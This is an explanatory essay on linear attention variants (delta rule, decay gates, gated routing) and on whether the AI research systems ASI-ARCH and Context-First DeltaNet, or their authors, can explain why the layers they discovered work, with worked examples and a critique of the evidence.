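# Why AI-discovered attention variants such as gated routing work, and whether their creators understand them

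## Linear attention, gates, and what counts as explaining a design

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it. A token is a word or a fragment of a word, and the network represents each one as a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Some layers process each token separately, while attention layers carry information from one token to another, so that the prediction after "the capital of France is" can depend on the word "France". Attention requires a lot of computation on long texts, and researchers have spent years looking for substitutes that need less.

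Since 2025, AI systems have also been designing attention layers. They propose a new layer, write its code, train it, and use the result to choose the next attempt. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, ASI-ARCH. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) describes another, a team of AI agents that produced a layer named Context-First DeltaNet. Both systems found layers that outscored the human-designed layer they started from. Whether anyone knows why those layers work is a separate question, and asking it properly requires some math, most of it simple algebra.

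### From softmax attention to a fixed-size state

Standard attention comes from the transformer, the network design behind most language models. For each token, the layer multiplies the token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, break the rest into three steps. First, the layer scores every token so far by taking the dot product of its key with the current query. Second, it applies the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides each by their sum. This produces positive weights that add up to one, with most of the weight on the largest scores. Third, the layer averages the values using those weights. If the query matches one key much better than the others, the output is close to that key's value.

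The layer has to keep every key and value and go through all of them at each new token, so doubling the length of the text takes about four times the work.

Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, got around this by replacing the softmax with something that factorises. The idea is easiest to see if one simply drops the softmax. The output for query q_t is then the sum, over all earlier tokens i, of v_i (k_i^T q_t). Matrix multiplication does not care where the brackets go, so the same output is (the sum of v_i k_i^T) times q_t, and the sum in the brackets no longer involves the query. The layer can therefore keep a running total and throw the individual keys and values away:

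S_t = S_(t-1) + v_t k_t^T

o_t = S_t q_t

Here v_t k_t^T is an outer product, the matrix of products of each entry of v_t with each entry of k_t. The matrix S_t is the layer's state, and o_t is the output the layer computes from it. The state is the same size after a million tokens as after ten, so the work per token is constant and the total work grows linearly with the length of the text, which is why the method is called linear attention. Katharopoulos and colleagues reported predictions up to 4,000 times faster on very long sequences.

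A matrix of fixed size can hold only a limited amount of information. Suppose that all keys have length one and are at right angles to each other. Reading the state with k_i then returns exactly v_i, because the dot product of k_i with every other key is zero. But a space of d dimensions can hold only d such keys, so once the layer has stored more than d pairs, some keys must overlap, and reading with one of those keys returns a blend of values. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, tested this by giving a model a list of random key-value pairs and having it recall one of them. With keys of 64 dimensions, linear attention began to make errors at about 60 pairs. Softmax attention had no such limit, though it too had difficulty beyond 500 pairs.

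### The delta rule

Besides crowding, the running total's other weakness is that a sum cannot be revised, which is a problem even with a single key.

Suppose the values are numbers and k is a key vector of length one. Storing 3 under k gives the state S = 3k^T, and reading it with k returns 3. Now suppose later text replaces the 3 with 5. The additive rule makes the state 3k^T + 5k^T = 8k^T, so reading it with k returns 8, which is neither the old value nor the new one.

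Schlag and colleagues dealt with this by having the layer read before it writes. Given a new pair (k_t, v_t), the layer first looks up what the state currently returns for the key, which is u_t = S_(t-1) k_t. It forms a compromise between old and new, b_t v_t + (1 - b_t) u_t, where b_t is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current token. Then it subtracts the old entry u_t k_t^T and adds the compromise in its place. Most of the terms in u_t cancel, and what remains is the delta rule:

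S_t = S_(t-1) + b_t (v_t - S_(t-1) k_t) k_t^T

The layer writes only the difference between the new value and the value already stored, scaled by b. In the example u is 3, so with b = 1 the correction is 5 - 3 = 2, the state becomes 3k^T + 2k^T = 5k^T, and the read returns 5. With b = 1/2 it returns 4, and with b = 0 it still returns 3. Widrow and Hoff published this rule in 1960 as a learning rule for small networks, and one can also read it as a step towards solving a regression problem. A linear attention layer with this update is called a DeltaNet.

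Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026) point out in *Gated DeltaNet-2* that the clean result depends on the key having length one. It also holds only for the key being written. For example, suppose two keys of length one have a dot product of 0.6. If 3 is stored under the first and then 5 under the second, with b = 1, the second key correctly reads back as 5. But the first now reads back as 4.92 instead of 3, because 60% of the correction is added to it as well. The additive rule does worse on both, giving 6 for the first and 6.8 for the second. So the delta rule corrects the entry it addresses but can damage entries stored under overlapping keys. How often that happens depends on which keys the network learns to produce.

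### Decay gates

A gate is a learned number, usually between 0 and 1, that scales a signal. The network typically computes it by taking a weighted sum of the token's vector and squashing the result with the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The b_t of the delta rule is already a gate. A decay gate a_t works on the whole state just before each write:

S_t = a_t S_(t-1) + v_t k_t^T

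Apart from details, this is the rule in Mamba2, a human-designed competitor of DeltaNet. By token t, the recurrence has multiplied a value stored at token i by a_(i+1) times a_(i+2) and so on up to a_t. If the gate stays at 0.99, half of a stored value is gone after 69 tokens. At 0.9, this takes fewer than seven. Since the gate depends on the input, it can change from token to token, and a single token at which a_t is close to 0 wipes the memory, which could be useful where one document ends and another begins.

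A decay gate shrinks everything stored in the state by the same proportion. Schlag and colleagues set out the exact difference from the delta rule in an appendix. Suppose the state holds 7 under one key and 3 under a second key at right angles to the first, and a new value of 5 arrives for the second key. A gated rule that Peng and colleagues proposed in 2021 can halve the state and add half of the new value. The second key then returns 4, and the first returns 3.5, although no new value arrived for it. The delta rule with b = 1/2 also returns 4 for the second key, but it leaves the first at 7.

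Each rule lacks what the other has. The delta rule edits one entry at a time and has no quick way to clear the rest, while decay clears quickly and cannot aim. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, put the two together in a layer named Gated DeltaNet:

S_t = a_t S_(t-1) (I - b_t k_t k_t^T) + b_t v_t k_t^T

where I is the identity matrix. With a_t = 1 this is the delta rule again, rearranged. Later human designs cut the gates finer. Kimi Delta Attention has a separate decay for each coordinate of the key, and in Gated DeltaNet-2 Hatamizadeh and colleagues also split b_t, so that one set of gates controls how much the layer erases and another how much it writes. Context-First DeltaNet started from that last design.

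Gates on a memory go back to the recurrent networks of the 1990s and 2000s, where a gate depended on both the network's previous state and the current input. Modern gates depend only on the input, which, as Yang and colleagues note, allows the hardware to process a long sequence in parallel during training. Any new layer, whether designed by a person or a machine, has to train quickly, because a slow one is of little use even if its memory is good.

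### Paths, routers and competition

A layer may run several computations, called paths, side by side on the same tokens, each of which uses earlier tokens in a different way. One path might be a delta-rule memory and another a short convolution, which is a weighted sum over the last few tokens and suits local patterns such as set phrases. A set of gates, called a router, controls how much each path contributes for each token. The layer multiplies each path's output by its gate and adds the results.

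A router commonly turns its raw scores into weights with either a softmax or independent sigmoid gates. A softmax router applies to paths the function that standard attention applies to tokens, so raising one path's score lowers the other paths' weights. If three paths have scores 2, 0 and 0, their weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If the second score rises to 2, the weights become 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, so the first path loses two fifths of its weight although its own score hasn't changed. An independent sigmoid gate computes each path's weight from that path's score alone. With the same change in scores, the weights go from 0.88, 0.50 and 0.50 to 0.88, 0.88 and 0.50, so the first path is unaffected.

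Softmax divides a fixed total weight among the paths, so the layer cannot turn them all up or all down at once. Sigmoid gates allow this, but the overall size of the output then varies with the gates, and some other part of the network has to compensate for that. It is hard to predict which arrangement should train better, and Xu and colleagues report both kinds among the strongest layers that ASI-ARCH found.

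### Ablation and perplexity

In an ablation, researchers remove or change one component, keep the rest fixed, train the model again and compare the results. They often compare perplexity, which is calculated by averaging the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each token that came next, then exponentiating the average. A model that always spreads its probability evenly over 20 possible tokens, including the correct one, has a perplexity of 20, and lower is better. Some papers, including the one by Liu and colleagues, report the average before exponentiating, which they call negative log-likelihood. Perplexities are only comparable on the same text, split into tokens the same way.

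In a good example of an ablation, Schlag and colleagues trained linear attention models on Wikipedia articles and changed only the update rule, plus the extra parameters (learned numbers) that the gate b_t needs, about 16,000 in the smaller models and 33,000 in the larger. In models with 40 million parameters, the additive rule reached a test perplexity of 38.3 and the delta rule 35.5, against 34.1 for softmax attention. With 90 million parameters, the figures were 33.0, 31.5 and 29.6. The delta rule closed two thirds of the additive rule's gap to softmax attention in the smaller model and somewhat under half in the larger.

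So the update rule caused the gain, but why it did is less clear. The argument for the delta rule was based on crowding, which occurs when a text is longer than the state can hold, and the models in the main comparison did have states that were too small. In an appendix, the same researchers enlarged the state until it had as many dimensions as the text had tokens, so that crowding was no longer inevitable. The delta rule still lowered perplexity, from 38.8 to 35.0 with one way of processing the keys and from 38.8 to 37.0 with another, so crowding cannot be the whole reason. The ability to revise an entry is a better candidate. In an artificial task where keys received new values partway through a sequence, the additive rule failed whether or not the state had spare capacity.

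A real ablation requires a training run for each component, which adds up to a lot of computation for a thousand designs. ASI-ARCH instead compares finished designs that differ in a few parts and infers what each part contributed. Xu and colleagues describe this as "approximating an ablation study". The approximation is less reliable when the designs are less closely matched.

### Four questions about a design

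People who disagree about whether anyone understands a given layer often mean different things by "understand." It helps to ask four questions separately.

1. What does the design compute? The answer is an equation or a piece of code, together with whatever follows from it by algebra.
2. Which component causes the gain? Ablations answer this.
3. Why does that component cause it, and when should it fail? An answer names a mechanism, a chain of causes stated well enough to predict when the gain will disappear.
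4. What does a trained network do with it? A layer permits many behaviours and training picks some of them, so one has to look inside.

Whether the design surprised its makers is a separate question from these, because a layer may have a good explanation or none, whether or not it did what its inventor hoped.

The first two are routine, though sometimes expensive. Most disagreement is about the third, because almost any component comes with a plausible explanation, and the mechanism it describes may play no part in the result. The second half of the question is meant to rule out reasons that would fit every outcome and so explain none of them. Liu and colleagues built a version of this requirement into their system, where each proposal has to state why the change should help and what experimental outcome would count against it.

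### The decay gate as a test case

The decay gate is a useful test case for these questions because it is very simple. It multiplies one matrix by one number.

The formula above fully answers the first question, since it gives how much of a stored value is left after any sequence of gate settings. The second question has a fairly good answer. Yang and colleagues trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, and Gated DeltaNet had a lower perplexity on Wikipedia text (16.42) than DeltaNet (17.71). This compares two whole models, so it is close to an ablation of the decay gate but not exactly one.

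Yang and colleagues offer a mechanism in answer to the third question. The state has a fixed size, so irrelevant material builds up in it until stored values blur together, and the gate helps by clearing that material out. If this is right, decay should help when the text is full of distractions and hurt when there is little to clear and the model only has to remember one thing for a long time. They tested this with a needle-in-a-haystack task, in which the model has to give the value from a key-value pair hidden in a long stretch of filler.

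| Share of values recalled (%) | DeltaNet (no decay) | Mamba2 (decay, no delta rule) | Gated DeltaNet (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive filler, 8,000 tokens | 98.8 | 30.4 | 91.8 |
| Essays as filler, number to recall, 4,000 tokens | 18.6 | 56.2 | 92.2 |
| Essays as filler, long random identifier to recall, 4,000 tokens | 22.4 | 4.6 | 27.6 |

The first two rows fit the mechanism, but it cannot explain the third by itself. The filler is still essays, so Mamba2, which can clear its memory, should beat DeltaNet, which cannot. Instead, Mamba2 does far worse. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the delta rule being better at memorising complex patterns. That may well be right, but it is a second mechanism, and someone who knew only the first would have expected Mamba2 to do better.

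The first row is also puzzling, because Gated DeltaNet trails DeltaNet even though it contains DeltaNet as a special case, with the gate left at 1. Leaving the gate there would have been best on repetitive filler, but the trained network evidently did not quite do so. The gated model trails at 2,000 tokens as well as at 8,000, scoring 88.4 against 96.8 at the shorter length. Training used sequences of 4,000 tokens, so excess length might explain the gap at 8,000 but not the one at 2,000. The equation allows the better score, so the shortfall comes from what the network learned, which cannot be worked out from the layer's algebra.

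Another possible explanation is that the gate helps mainly by favouring recent tokens, and that clearing memory has little to do with it. Decay gives recent tokens more weight than distant ones, and in ordinary text recent words are usually the better guide to the next one. If this explanation is right, a fixed decay that ignores the input should do nearly as well as the gate. RetNet, an earlier model with a constant decay, did badly in the same comparison, with a perplexity of 19.08 against 16.56 for Mamba2. This is evidence against the explanation, but it is not decisive, because the two models also differ in other respects.

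The picture is even less settled outside language. Irie and Gershman mention unpublished experiments in which decay hurt performance in certain games that a network learns to play by trial and error, and they advise practitioners to try both DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet on a new task. That advice is sensible while the third question is still open, since a full answer would let us predict which games those are. Even within linear attention, the details still have to be settled by experiment. *Elucidating the Design Space of Decay in Linear Attention* (2025) compares ways of computing the decay and examines whether one number suffices or each coordinate needs its own, and whether the model still needs a separate signal for token positions.

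The fourth question calls for a different kind of work, because the scores in the table alone are compatible with both the clearing account and the recency account. One could record the gate a_t at each token in a trained Gated DeltaNet. The clearing account implies that a_t drops where the subject changes, while the recency account suggests that it stays near a constant. One could then hold the gate at 1 wherever it drops and check whether recall on the essay filler falls to DeltaNet's level.

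## The gated routing designs that ASI-ARCH found

The layers that ASI-ARCH found have several paths and many gates, so even stating what they compute takes more work than it does for the decay gate. *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (Liu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) first described the system and its designs. The paper by Xu and colleagues is a later revision of it under a new title.

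### How the system searches

ASI-ARCH repeats a cycle with three modules, all built on OpenAI's language models o3 and GPT-4.1. The Researcher takes an existing design as the parent, proposes a change, writes a motivation for it and codes the new layer. One agent writes both the motivation and the code, because a separate programmer given only the motivation often produces something other than the intended layer. Before training, checks reject designs that repeat an old idea, designs whose computation grows too fast with text length, and designs that let a token use information from later tokens.

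The Engineer trains and tests the new layer. If the code crashes, the Engineer gets the error log and has to fix the code. The system stops any run that takes two or three times as long as comparable runs. The Analyst then compares the results with those of the baselines and the design's closest relatives, and writes up what appears to have worked.

All of this goes into a shared database that later cycles draw on. A second database holds summaries of research papers on linear attention, so the Analyst can look up known fixes for the weakness it has just found. The paper reports nearly 100 summarised papers, but the documentation in the project's code repository mentions hundreds.

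ASI-ARCH runs an evolutionary search in which a language model makes each mutation. The system keeps a pool of its 50 best designs, picks a parent at random from the top ten, and shows the Researcher four designs from the other 40 as examples. To encourage variety, it ran 200 cycles before first updating the pool, then updated it after every 50 designs. If a layer with several gated paths reaches the top ten, its layout can spread quickly through the descendants. All the designs descend from DeltaNet, so a hundred similar winners from this search are much weaker evidence for a design idea than a hundred winners from separate searches would be.

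### From 1,773 designs to five

The system first trained 1,773 designs with about 20 million parameters each, on one billion tokens. Of these, 1,350 (76%) beat DeltaNet on both training loss and benchmark scores, so the first filter was loose. It also used only 500 questions per benchmark.

Liu, Nan and colleagues then removed designs that had become too complex or too large, and trained about 400 of the rest at 340 million parameters, again on one billion tokens. They counted 106 of these as state of the art. In their table, these designs have a lower final training loss and a higher average test score than Gated DeltaNet at the larger size. The researchers chose five designs for the last round and trained them on 15 billion tokens. The small models took about 10,000 GPU-hours in total, and so did the larger ones.

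In the revised paper, Xu and colleagues give different figures for the later stages. They say they retrained about 150 designs at 340 million parameters, kept 105, and trained five finalists at 1.3 billion parameters.

SpectralContextMixer is among the 106 selected designs, yet the table gives it a loss of 5.15 at the small size, against 4.57 for DeltaNet. Either the first filter had exceptions or the table has a mistake. The system also discarded any design whose loss was more than 10% below DeltaNet's, on the assumption that it must be using future tokens. This rule is sensible in a field where real differences are small, but it would also have discarded any genuine improvement that large.

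Size is another complication, since each added path can bring its own parameters. Liu, Nan and colleagues report that most designs stayed between 400 and 600 million parameters throughout the search, which they take as evidence that the system wasn't just adding components. These counts must be for the larger configuration, where they list DeltaNet at 340 million. If so, most designs were already larger than DeltaNet early in the search, and the stable range shows only that they didn't keep growing.

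### The five finalists

All five finalists multiply each path's output by its gate and add up the results. They differ mostly in how the router calculates the gates, written below as g_i for path i. Attention layers usually have several heads, which do the same kind of computation in parallel with their own learned parameters. The models in this search had eight heads per layer, and many of the design choices apply to each head separately. The paper describes each finalist in a few sentences without equations. These descriptions translate into formulas fairly directly, though sometimes in more than one way.

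PathGateFusionNet has a router with two stages. The first stage divides a fixed budget between copying the token's own information forward and using context. The second stage divides the context share among a short-range path, a long-range path and the delta-rule memory. Let c be the share for copying, and let r_short, r_long and r_delta be three shares that add up to one. The weights are then

g_copy = c
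g_short = (1 - c) r_short
g_long = (1 - c) r_long
g_delta = (1 - c) r_delta

With c = 0.3 and context shares of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the weights come to 0.30, 0.35, 0.14 and 0.21. For any one token, an ordinary softmax over the four paths could have produced the same weights. But in an ordinary softmax, raising the short-range path's score would take weight from all three other paths, while with two stages it takes weight only from the long-range path and the delta-rule memory, not from copying. PathGateFusionNet also has an output gate for each head and a small residual connection that is always on.

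ContentSharpRouter keeps the single softmax but divides the scores by a temperature T, which each head learns for itself:

g_i = exp(z_i / T) / (exp(z_1 / T) + ... + exp(z_n / T))

where z_i is the score for path i. A low temperature exaggerates differences between scores and makes the routing sharp, and a high one evens the weights out. The scores depend on the token's vector and on summary statistics of the path outputs, so the router has some information about what each path has produced before it weighs them.

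The stated purpose of the temperature is to prevent the gates from collapsing too early. A router collapses when one path gets nearly all the weight. In training, the correction that reaches a path is proportional to that path's weight, so a path with almost no weight learns almost nothing, and training does little to raise its weight again. A learned temperature can help if it stays high early in training, but the formula doesn't force it to. The temperature also doesn't necessarily expand what the layer can compute. If each head calculates its scores with its own final matrix, dividing the scores by T is equivalent to dividing that matrix by T, and training could have found the rescaled matrix without a temperature. In that case, the temperature would affect only the course of training.

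FusionGatedFIRNet drops the softmax and gives each path an independent sigmoid gate, so a local path and a global path can both be fully open for the same token. (FIR stands for finite impulse response, which here means a convolution of fixed length.) It also adds one retention parameter per head to the delta rule, which most likely means that it uses Gated DeltaNet's update rule with a learned constant a in place of the input-dependent gate a_t. A head with a = 0.999 would lose half of a stored value after about 690 tokens, roughly a third of the 2,048-token training sequences, and a head with a smaller a would forget sooner. Heads can therefore specialise in long or short memory, but they can't clear their memory in response to the input, as Gated DeltaNet can.

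HierGateNet also has a two-stage router, but its first stage divides the weight between local and global paths, and its second divides each group's share among its paths. Each path in each head has a floor, a minimum weight that is learned and varies with the context. Liu, Nan and colleagues say the delta-rule memory most needs this protection because long-range information depends on it.

AdaMultiPathGateNet builds each path's score from three parts: one that is the same everywhere in the layer, one for the head and one for the individual token. Assuming that the layer adds them up, the score of path i in head h at token t is

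z = z_layer(i) + z_head(h, i) + z_token(t, h, i)

A gate that computes a score for every token and head and adds a constant could already represent this sum. The extra terms let the network learn an overall preference for a path separately from adjustments for particular tokens. The layer also has a small fixed floor and an entropy penalty, which adds to the training loss when the weights become too uneven.

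Three of the five designs (ContentSharpRouter, HierGateNet and AdaMultiPathGateNet) include a mechanism whose stated purpose is to stop the router from collapsing. Much of the apparent complexity in these layers is there to keep the routing working.

### One token through four paths

To see how much these choices matter, suppose that for one token the router gives a score of 2 to a short convolution, 1 to the delta-rule memory, and 0 to both a long convolution and a direct copy. These scores are made up for illustration.

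| Router | Short convolution | Delta-rule memory | Long convolution | Copy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, temperature 1 | 0.610 | 0.225 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 1 |
| Softmax, temperature 0.5 | 0.853 | 0.115 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 1 |
| Independent sigmoid gates | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 2.61 |
| Temperature 0.5, floor of 0.05 set aside first | 0.733 | 0.142 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 1 |
| Temperature 0.5, floor of 0.05 by clipping | 0.798 | 0.108 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 1 |

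At temperature 1, the short convolution gets 2.7 times the weight of the delta-rule memory. Halving the temperature squares this ratio to 7.4 and leaves the two paths with a score of 0 with almost no weight. The entropy of the weights falls from 1.05 to 0.51. Four equal weights would have an entropy of 1.39, and an entropy penalty would move the weights in that direction.

With sigmoid gates, the same scores still give the short convolution the most weight, but the delta-rule memory now gets 83% as much, and a path with a score of 0 is half open. Adding 5 to all four scores would open every path almost completely, whereas it would leave softmax weights unchanged because they depend only on the differences between scores.

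The table shows two ways to implement a floor of 0.05. Both fit the written description, so one would have to read the code to find out which a given finalist uses. One method sets aside 0.05 for each of the four paths and shares out the remaining 0.80 by softmax. The other, clipping, computes the softmax, raises any weight below 0.05 to 0.05, and rescales the weights to add up to one, which pushes the smallest slightly back under the floor, as the table shows. Setting weight aside changes the weights of nearly every token, while clipping changes them only when a path would otherwise drop below the floor. At temperature 1, clipping would have left this token's weights unchanged.

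### Existing names for the parts

The gated routing designs that ASI-ARCH found can be described in existing terms with very little trouble, which suggests that the system did not invent a new kind of part. Liu, Nan and colleagues nevertheless present ASI-ARCH as a shift "from automated optimization to automated innovation".

The overall layout is a mixture of experts, an idea from the early 1990s in which a gating network weights the outputs of several smaller networks according to the input. Liu, Nan and colleagues make this comparison for another of the 106 designs, HybridGateFlow, which adds a short convolution, a long convolution and a direct copy to the delta-rule output. The mixtures of experts in current language models usually send each token to only a few experts to save computation, and their experts are normally copies of one kind of network with different parameters. Here every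 path runs for every token, the gates only scale the results, and the paths perform different kinds of computation, such as a convolution and a delta-rule memory. Both features had precedents, since the original mixtures of experts also ran every expert, and researchers in image recognition had already combined a convolution branch and an attention branch using weights computed from the image.

Two-stage routing also dates from the 1990s, under the name hierarchical mixture of experts. Temperature, the setting that controls how random a chatbot's answers are, came into machine learning from statistical physics. Language models used gated convolutions years before this search. The DeltaNet that ASI-ARCH began with already applied short convolutions four tokens wide. The finalists put convolutions on separate paths that can contribute directly to the output.

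The retention parameter in FusionGatedFIRNet is close to the constant decay in RetNet. *Linear Attention Architectures* compares DeltaNet and three of its human-designed successors, and writes all four in a common notation that shows how they differ in memory decay and erasing. A delta rule with a constant decay would need no new symbols in such a notation.

The floors and the entropy penalty have a close precedent in reinforcement learning, where programs that learn by trial and error often reserve a small probability for every action or get a bonus for high entropy, so that they do not settle on one action too soon. They also loosely resemble load balancing, the practice of training a mixture of experts so that no expert goes unused. Load balancing normally evens out the use of experts across many tokens, so a router that sends half of the tokens entirely to one path and half entirely to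 another is perfectly balanced, although the entropy of each token's weights is zero. A floor for every token prevents this by forcing the router to blend paths for each one.

The least familiar part is probably HierGateNet's floor, because it is learned and changes with the context. Still, it is fully described as a minimum weight that a small network computes from the input. The floor and each of the five layers are unusual combinations of ordinary parts, so the existing vocabulary was enough to describe them. This doesn't make them unoriginal, since Gated DeltaNet is also a combination of two known rules, and people rightly count it as an invention.

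### Counts of components and ideas

The five finalists may not be representative of all the designs. Liu, Nan and colleagues had a separate language model read the motivation for every design and list the components the design was meant to change. They sorted the roughly 5,000 resulting mentions, nearly three per design, by hand into 40 categories. The system clearly favoured gating mechanisms and convolutions, while physics-inspired mechanisms were rare. About nine in ten of the 106 winning designs also have names containing some form of "gate", "route" or "fuse".

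These counts are based on the designs' motivations, which can differ from their code. For example, a router inherited unchanged from a parent design may not appear in the motivation. The preference also has at least two possible explanations besides merit. Liu, Nan and colleagues suggest that it reflects biases in the literature the language models were trained on. It may also reflect convenience, because each new layer had to accept the same inputs and return the same outputs as DeltaNet, and adding a gated path is one of the easiest ways to change a layer while meeting both requirements.

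The 106 winners also used fewer rare components than the other designs. Liu, Nan and colleagues conclude that the best designs rely on a core of proven techniques, much as human researchers do. They may be right, but sample size could explain part of the pattern. At three mentions per design, the winners account for about 300 of the 5,000 mentions, and a sample that small will miss many rare components by chance.

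They then had a language model label each component by its most likely source, either the summaries of human papers or the system's analyses of its own experiments. If neither was the likely source, the model labelled the component "original".

| Source of component (%) | Human literature | Own experiments | Original |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 106 winners | 48.6 | 44.8 | 6.6 |
| All other designs | 51.9 | 37.7 | 10.4 |

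The winning designs drew more on experience and were less often original. Liu, Nan and colleagues write that this "proves" that an AI must explore and learn from its own results to make breakthroughs, rather than merely reuse what worked before. The data are much too weak to prove this, because a language model assigned the labels by judging plausibility, and the paper reports no check of them against human judges or a second model.

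The categories also overlap. After each experiment, the system attached the three most relevant summaries of human papers to the record, so the next Researcher received literature and experience together. If an analysis recommends a sharper gate and an attached summary describes one, there may be no fact about which one the idea came from. Timing could also produce the same difference between the rows, because later designs had more accumulated analysis to draw on and descended from better parents. They would then score higher and draw more on experience even if the analyses did nothing to improve them.

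"Original" is the most doubtful label. It applies when an idea does not seem to come from the material given to the Researcher. But o3 and GPT-4.1 were trained on a vast amount of machine learning research, including work on mixtures of experts and load balancing, and an idea drawn from that training would count as original. The labelling model could also easily have attributed a new idea to the paper summary that most resembled it. So the 6.6%, about 20 components, is not a reliable upper or lower bound on the system's inventiveness.

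It is easier to establish what the winning layers compute than where they came from, because Liu, Nan and colleagues released the code for all 106. The code fully specifies the function each layer computes, including the kind of floor it uses. A competent engineer could write out the equations for the five finalists in an afternoon, since each computes a weighted sum of familiar operations with some familiar restrictions on the weights.

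## The reasons given by the AI system and by its authors

The released code specifies what each ASI-ARCH layer computes. A layer's creators would normally explain why it works, but here "creators" could mean either the language models that wrote the designs or the people who built the system. A model could write a correct explanation that no person has checked, and the people could understand their search procedure very well without understanding any of the layers it produced.

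### The motivation comes after the code

Every ASI-ARCH design comes with a written motivation, in which the Researcher explains what it changed and why. Xu and colleagues print the full prompt for this step, in which they tell the model to read the current code, write the new layer, and "only then provide the motivation explaining your implementation".

The reason may well come before the layer, even though the model writes it down afterwards, because the same prompt has the model analyse earlier results and plan a solution before it writes any code. The model also writes the motivation before anyone trains the layer, so, as with a prediction, it can't fit the motivation to the result.

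The justification for a design doesn't have to predict much. The prompt requires "solid theoretical justification" for every change, but it doesn't require a result that would show the justification to be wrong. The system behind Context-First DeltaNet does require one. A model with only the first instruction will justify every design, good or bad. Of the 1,773 designs, 423 failed the first filter, and all of those had motivations too.

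The summaries of human papers that the Researcher draws on are just as vague. For each paper, a language model predicts how the idea should affect results on ASI-ARCH's benchmarks, under instructions to avoid "specific percentage claims". Because the predictions don't say how large an improvement to expect, the results can hardly contradict them.

The check for repeated ideas also affects how the motivations are worded. It compares each new motivation with the five most similar earlier ones, and a language model classifies the design as new or repeated. A familiar layer described in new terms therefore has a better chance of passing than the same layer described plainly. When the system finds a repeat, it prompts a model for a fundamentally different design. The prompt suggests thermodynamics, neuroscience and topology as inspiration and includes an instruction to avoid the repeated motivation's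 terms in the new name. Some of the resulting vocabulary may describe real changes to the layer, but the check favors new wording whether or not the layer has changed.

Two other agents can edit the code after the motivation is written. A checker repairs faults such as the use of future tokens, and a debugger repairs crashes and slow code. Both have instructions to preserve the original idea, but neither has instructions to update the motivation if a repair changes that idea.

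The paper does not print any of the individual motivations. The closest substitute is Xu and colleagues' explanation of what parts of the five finalists are for. They write that HierGateNet's minimum weights stop important paths from collapsing. One could test this by removing the minimum weights and retraining the model. The explanation would be wrong if every path kept its weight, or if a path lost nearly all its weight but the model's scores held up.

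The stated reason for ContentSharpRouter's learned temperature is that it lets routing become sharper or softer. This is consistent with a temperature that falls, rises or hardly moves during training. The earlier version of the paper gave a more useful reason, that the temperature prevents the gates from collapsing too early. If that is right, one path should take over early in training when the temperature is fixed, which one could check in a single run.

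### Inferring causes from related designs

After each training run, the Analyst receives the new design's code, motivation and scores, along with the records of related designs, either ancestors or siblings (other designs with the same parent). Its prompt describes this comparison as an ablation study and instructs it to identify which changes caused the differences in performance, which components are essential and which are redundant.

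Comparing a new design with its parent sometimes shows which change caused an improvement. If the new design differs only in having a minimum weight for each path, and its loss is 0.05 lower, then the minimum weight caused the improvement, apart from random variation between runs. If the new design also has an entropy penalty, the 0.05 is the sum of three unknowns: the separate effects of the minimum weight and the penalty, and any extra effect of combining them. The minimum weight might have lowered the loss by 0.08 while the penalty raised it by 0.03, or the penalty might have caused the whole improvement. Finding out requires training two more designs, each with only one of the changes. With three changes there are eight possible combinations, and comparing the new design with its parent covers only two of them.

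The combined effect could easily be large here, because a minimum weight and an entropy penalty both keep the router from giving a path almost no weight. Removing one might do no harm while the other remains, so an Analyst that saw only that result could call the component redundant, even if removing both would ruin the model.

A sibling can supply a missing combination, but only if it differs in exactly the right part. Such a sibling is less likely because the Researcher's instructions are to make significant modifications, "not just tweaks". Large changes are a reasonable way to look for better layers, but they make it harder to learn what each part does.

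Random variation is a further problem. The prompt gives the Analyst the scores of small DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet models for reference. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of commonsense reasoning, they scored 0.296 and 0.282, or 148 and 141 correct answers out of 500. Guessing would get about 125. The sampling error on each score is about ten questions, so a difference of seven is almost no evidence that either model is better. On a reading comprehension task, one model got one question right and the other got two.

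Yet the Analyst's prompt requires it to describe capabilities instead of scores, with "commonsense reasoning improved significantly" as an example phrase, and to give the precise mechanism behind each improvement or decline. A difference of seven questions can therefore enter the database as a change in a cognitive ability, with a mechanism attached, and later cycles may build on it. The prompt does include a warning against unsupported speculation, and the training loss is a steadier measure than these scores, but because the Analyst has to explain every difference, it will sometimes give a mechanism for one that is due to chance.

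Larger models don't remove the problem. Allen-Zhu, in *Physics of Language Models*, warns that noise often dominates comparisons between architectures even with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of training. In ASI-ARCH's own results, two similar designs, both named FusionGateX, had nearly identical training losses at 340 million parameters (3.4298 and 3.4291), but their average test scores were 43.37 and 42.48. That gap of 0.89 points is larger than the margin by which some of the selected designs beat Gated DeltaNet. With only one run of each, we can't tell whether it comes from a real difference between the two layers or from chance.

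### How the fitness score favours designs that read well

ASI-ARCH ranks its designs by a fitness score in which a language model's opinion counts for a third:

Fitness = (1/3) [σ(loss improvement) + σ(benchmark improvement) + judge]

Here σ is the sigmoid function, and both improvements are relative to the baseline. The judge is a language model that rates each design from 1 to 10 for qualities such as complexity, efficiency, elegance and novelty. DeltaNet is set at 5 and Gated DeltaNet at 10, and the system rescales the rating to between 0 and 1. Since Gated DeltaNet is already at the top of the scale, the judge cannot rate any design above it.

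The judge's share of the formula is fixed at a third, but its influence grows as designs improve because the sigmoid flattens out. One extra point from the judge always adds 1/9, or 0.111, to the sum in the brackets. A design whose loss equals the baseline's can gain the same amount by raising its scaled loss improvement from 0 to 0.45. A design at 2 would have to reach 4.8, an increase about six times as large. Above 2.1, no reduction in loss can add as much as one point from the judge, since the sigmoid has less than 0.111 left to rise.

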